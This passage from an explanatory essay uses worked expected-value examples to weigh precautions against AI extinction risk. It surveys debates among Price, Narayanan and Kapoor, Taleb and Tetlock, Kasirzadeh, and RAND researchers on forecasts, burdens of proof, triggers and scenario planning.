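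Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 and a precaution costs 1, in the same units. If the precaution removes a fifth of the risk, it is worth taking when the probability of disaster is above 1/(0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5%. A skeptic puts the probability at 0.4% and a worried expert at 3%, close to the two groups' median estimates of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament. The skeptic expects the precaution to save 0.8, which is less than it costs, and the expert expects it to save 6. If the precaution removes half of the risk, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and both should take it even though they still disagree about the probability.

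Better calibration changes this decision only if it moves someone's estimate across the threshold. If a long record showed that the expert's 3% should be 1%, the expert would still be right to pay for the precaution that removes a fifth of the risk, but would not be if the correct figure were 0.3%.

Being unsure of the probability is not in itself a reason to do nothing. Someone who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2% has an average estimate of 1.05%, which is above the 0.5% threshold. A quick study that settled the question before they paid for the precaution would still be worth up to 0.4, because there is an even chance that the figure is 0.1%, in which case the precaution costs 0.8 more than it saves.

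Passing the threshold is also not enough if the same money could do more good elsewhere. If each unit is $10 million, the precaution costs $10 million and the disaster $10 billion. Suppose spending $10 million on fraud prevention would prevent $30 million in losses, about 3% of the AI-related losses the FBI recorded for 2025.

| Use of $10 million | Expected saving, skeptic (0.4%) | Expected saving, worried expert (3%) |
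|---|---|---|
| Fraud prevention | $30 million | $30 million |
| Precaution that removes a fifth of the risk | $8 million | $60 million |
| Precaution that removes half of the risk | $20 million | $150 million |

The skeptic thinks the more effective precaution is worth its cost, but would rather prevent fraud. The expert prefers either precaution to preventing fraud. The choice between the more effective precaution and fraud prevention changes at a probability of 0.6%, so calibration can matter for priorities even when everyone agrees that both options are worth the money.

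The fraud figure is uncertain because the FBI counts losses, not how much a new program would prevent. But a bank could test such a program on some of its customers and find out within a year. Nobody can run that trial for a precaution against extinction, and some precautions might increase the risk. If a precaution has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a fifth and a 40% chance of raising it by a fifth, the average reduction is only 4%, and the threshold rises from 0.5% to 2.5%.

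Even the skeptic's 0.4% chance of human extinction amounts to 32 million deaths on average in a world of 8 billion people, so a precaution that removed 1% of that risk would save 320,000 lives on average. On these numbers, the skeptic and the expert should both support almost any affordable precaution that works. Much of the debate is therefore about whether to trust such numbers.

### A low bar for large dangers

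The philosopher Huw Price had defended attention to existential risk against *Nature*'s editorial. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold, and argued for hours against the launch. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000 launches, but engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100.

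For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, which is commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times higher. The aviation figure covers a single flight and the superforecasters' figure covers 78 years, so the comparison is loose, but adjusting for that would not make 0.38% look safe.

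Price concludes that people who dismiss a danger of extinction have a heavier burden of proof than people who worry about it, because wrongly dismissing it would be much worse than wrongly worrying about it. Similarly, emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones.

One objection is that the engineers could measure their seals, while estimates for AI are guesswork. Price replies that risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could justify any precaution by describing a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the current debate, but it leaves open how small a probability must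 be before people may ignore it.

Price's principle covers only the probability and the loss. The rule above also includes the cost of a precaution and how well it works, so a low bar for investigating a danger doesn't mean a low bar for every measure against it. With invented figures and a loss of 1,000, the thresholds might be:

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Lowest probability that justifies it |
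|---|---|---|---|
| Expert inquiry | 0.01 | 2% | 0.05% |
| Safety testing program | 1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| Long halt to AI development | 100 | 50% | 20% |

The skeptic would fund the inquiry, and the worried expert would fund both the inquiry and the testing program. Neither would support the halt, though both take the danger seriously.

### Whether governments should use extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter only by counting similar cases, deducing it from a trusted theory, or pointing to a good forecasting record. Estimates of asteroid risk meet this standard. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear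 tests help them estimate how big an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide.

Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable cases or theory from which to estimate the risk of extinction from AI, and forecasters' estimates are correspondingly scattered. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. A good record on other questions doesn't make a forecaster's estimate of this risk much more reliable, just as predicting elections well gives someone no special authority on whether aliens will land.

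They also argue that scores can't expose people who exaggerate rare dangers. In their example, true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One forecaster always states the true probability, and the other never goes below 1%. If they answer different questions, the first would need about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of a better log score. If they answer the same questions, about 160,000 would put the expected gap between their scores at two standard errors, but that is still too many to collect for events resembling human extinction.

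Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government can legitimately limit people's freedom only if it gives them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason for a company that wants to release an AI model openly. They therefore place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, while Price places it on people who dismiss the danger. These views are compatible at the extremes, since an inquiry restricts nobody and a halt restricts many people, but they conflict over measures in between, such as compulsory tests before a model's release.

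A government that refuses to use a probability still makes a judgment about the risk. If it declines a precaution because it costs too much, it is acting as if p × r × L were less than C. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgment themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented on their essay that such deep uncertainty should make them doubt that claim too.

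Another reader raised a problem with estimating how much any precaution would achieve. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies already try to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions. Nobody can say what AI development without precautions would look like, so the baseline for a figure like "a fifth of the risk" is unclear.

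Narayanan and Kapoor also compare arguments for prioritizing extinction risk to Pascal's wager. If the loss includes everyone who might ever live, even a tiny probability of extinction means that preventing it is always the top priority. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They accept a role for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, which people can check.

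They develop this approach with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announces a nonprofit to study how society adapts to AI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of that transformation will depend mostly on how fast people and organizations change. They want a broad set of defenses and consider the most neglected to be resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

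Kapoor and colleagues also want to measure progress toward AI that improves itself, to get early warnings. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. The team concludes that AI can't yet do open-ended research and plans to repeat the tests as models improve. A government could follow this program without agreeing on a probability of extinction, but it would still have to decide how much to spend on resilience and how much on making AI systems safer.

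### Losses that yes-or-no questions miss

In 2022, the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and several colleagues objected to forecasting tournaments. They called superforecasting a "masquerade" because yes-or-no questions give little information about "fat-tailed" losses, where a few extreme events cause much of the total harm.

Suppose two models of epidemics both give a 10% chance that the next one will kill more than 1 million people. In the first model, the chance that such an epidemic kills more than x million is 1/x². In the second it is 1/x^1.1, which falls much more slowly. If deaths can't exceed 8 billion, an epidemic that passes 1 million kills 2 million people on average in the first model and about 7 million in the second. Two forecasters who use these models will both say 10% (p in the rule) and receive the same score, although one expects more than three times as many deaths (L) from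 such an epidemic.

An organizer can distinguish the thin-tailed model from the fat-tailed one by also asking about higher death tolls. The chance of more than 10 million deaths is 0.1% in the thin-tailed model and 0.8% in the fat-tailed one. But forecasts of such rare events are hard to score.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the superforecasting project never tried to estimate extreme losses. Its sponsors wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and chose events that experts thought had a 10–90% chance. They see their work and Taleb's as complementary. Training and selecting forecasters makes warnings more accurate, while Taleb's group argues for raising the alarm more readily. They illustrate the difference with hypothetical figures, loosely based on tournament results:

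| Share of real dangers caught | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which forecasters would raise the alarm. Superforecasters do better in every row, but their advantage is smallest in the last one. A government that insists on missing almost nothing will therefore get many false alarms, even from excellent forecasters. This supports Taleb's doubts about how much tournaments can help with extreme risks.

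Tetlock and colleagues also concede to Taleb that they expect training to help less as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested how superforecasters perform on extreme risks. But they argue that precaution also depends on probabilities. Taleb's group accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous, and dismissing those requires judging how plausible each claim is. Otherwise, any group with a frightening story could veto a new technology, from genetically modified crops to a particle accelerator.

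Suppose intelligence briefings in the fall of 2019 had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. If preparing would have removed a fifth of the risk, and the loss from a pandemic was 100 times the cost of preparing, a prudent US president should have prepared only if the chance was above 5%, so the better forecast would have changed the decision. If the loss was 1,000 times the cost, the president should have prepared even at 1%, and a good estimate of the damage would have mattered more than the briefings.

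### How present harms could build up to a catastrophe

These arguments mostly treat present harms and existential risks as separate problems. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions that separation in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). On the usual, "decisive" view, a very powerful AI causes an abrupt catastrophe. On the "accumulative" view, many smaller AI harms gradually weaken institutions until a shock causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover. Greenhouse gases do damage in a similar way, since each emission is minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly.

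Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments respond to unrest with more surveillance, which causes more unrest. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Societies might survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to manage. For example, a government that nobody trusts will struggle to get people to follow its instructions after a blackout.

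If this account is right, work on present harms also reduces existential risk, and its value should include both benefits, though the second may be small. If the fraud program in the earlier example also removed 1% of the distant risk, that would add $3 million to its $30 million benefit for the worried expert, and $0.4 million for the skeptic. The program would have to remove 10% of the distant risk to double its value for the expert.

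The scenario shows how a collapse might happen but not how likely it is. Societies also repair damage, and Kasirzadeh's own diagram of the process includes partial recoveries. The argument is a reason to give extra weight to harms that could spread, such as attacks on power grids or the loss of reliable information, but it adds little weight to a harm like wage theft, which may deserve attention simply because it hurts people now.

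### Measures that reduce both kinds of risk

Some precautions reduce both present and distant risks. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn that US critical infrastructure is becoming dependent on AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A power company that can run its grid without AI is better protected against ordinary software faults now and against attacks by much more capable AI later. But it has to train staff and maintain equipment that it may rarely use.

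Government experts who can test AI systems could also help with both present and distant risks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed highly accurate before hospitals used it, but it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. An agency that learned to catch such failures would be better prepared to examine more dangerous systems. But its engineers would need patient records for one job and access to unreleased AI models for the other, and each engineer can do only one job at a time.

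A shared measure is often less effective against each risk than a specialized one. Suppose $10 million spent on a shared measure would prevent $15 million in fraud and remove a tenth of the distant risk:

| Use of $10 million | Expected saving, skeptic (0.4%) | Expected saving, worried expert (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud prevention only | $30 million | $30 million |
| Distant risk only (removes a fifth) | $8 million | $60 million |
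| Shared measure | $19 million | $45 million |

Both people think the shared measure is worth more than it costs, and each prefers it to the other's favorite, though it is neither's first choice. This makes it a good compromise for a government whose advisers can't agree on the probability. If they did agree, a specialized measure would be a better choice in this example.

### Triggers tied to observable events

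Governments can also postpone an expensive precaution until they see a sign that the danger is growing. Sarma and colleagues recommend matching each response to a different kind of evidence, in a 2026 RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction and review. Security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, even before companies release it, while help for workers can respond to job losses and falling wages. They also suggest rethinking plans if, for example, AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own.

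A trigger can resolve a disagreement about timing, but only for people whose decision depends on it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of seeing a certain warning sign by 2030, and a precaution is worth taking above 0.5%:

| Person | Estimate now | If the sign appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.4% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Worried expert | 3% | 12% | 2% |

The skeptic should wait and act only if the sign appears. The expert would act either way, so waiting gains the expert nothing and may lose time. Delay can also make the precaution less effective. If the precaution would remove only 4% of the risk by the time the sign appeared, the threshold for acting would rise to 2.5%, above even the skeptic's higher estimate.

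Some preparation has to come before the trigger. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programs and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waits for mass layoffs will act too late to protect the first people affected. Monitoring also costs money, and the best evidence on how far AI has automated AI research is in company records. Companies may not want to share these records, which could help competitors or invite regulation.

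Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, without dramatic changes in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them. Still, a government with full discretion can keep finding reasons to wait, and an agreed indicator can at least require officials to review their plans on a certain date.

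### Planning for several futures

Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like September 11, 2001, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues propose treating AGI the same way. Agencies would choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, including some in which AGI arrives very soon, and plan a response to each.

They then separate measures that are useful in every scenario from those that make sense only in some. Technical expertise, systems for tracking AI's abilities and forums for international talks would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety rules make more sense if it arrives soon, while waiting to see how jobs change makes more sense if it doesn't.

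Drawing up the plans takes few resources compared with carrying them out, but it still requires probabilities, because someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include. Tetlock and colleagues' argument about frivolous risks applies to that decision too. A scenario also doesn't show whether a policy would work. Sarma and colleagues note that officials learn little from a 20% forecast of an event unless they also know how their choices would change that probability. They want forecasters to estimate what would happen under different policies, which would supply the missing r in the rule for action.

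Preparing too much also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues list rules that large companies can afford and startups can't, obstacles to openly shared software, and limits on AI tools that could help defenders. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. They also accept that spending on speculative scenarios leaves less for present harms, and that people could use the threat of catastrophe to defend almost any amount of precaution.

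The trade-off is hardest if AGI is close. Some leaders of AI companies expect it within a few years, and Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their recommended preparations would not be ready by then. An agency that believes those leaders would have to move its experts to emergency work now, including some who test hospital software or investigate fraud. An agency that doesn't believe them could leave those experts where they are and train more. No plan suits both cases equally well, so the agency has to judge how likely an early arrival is.
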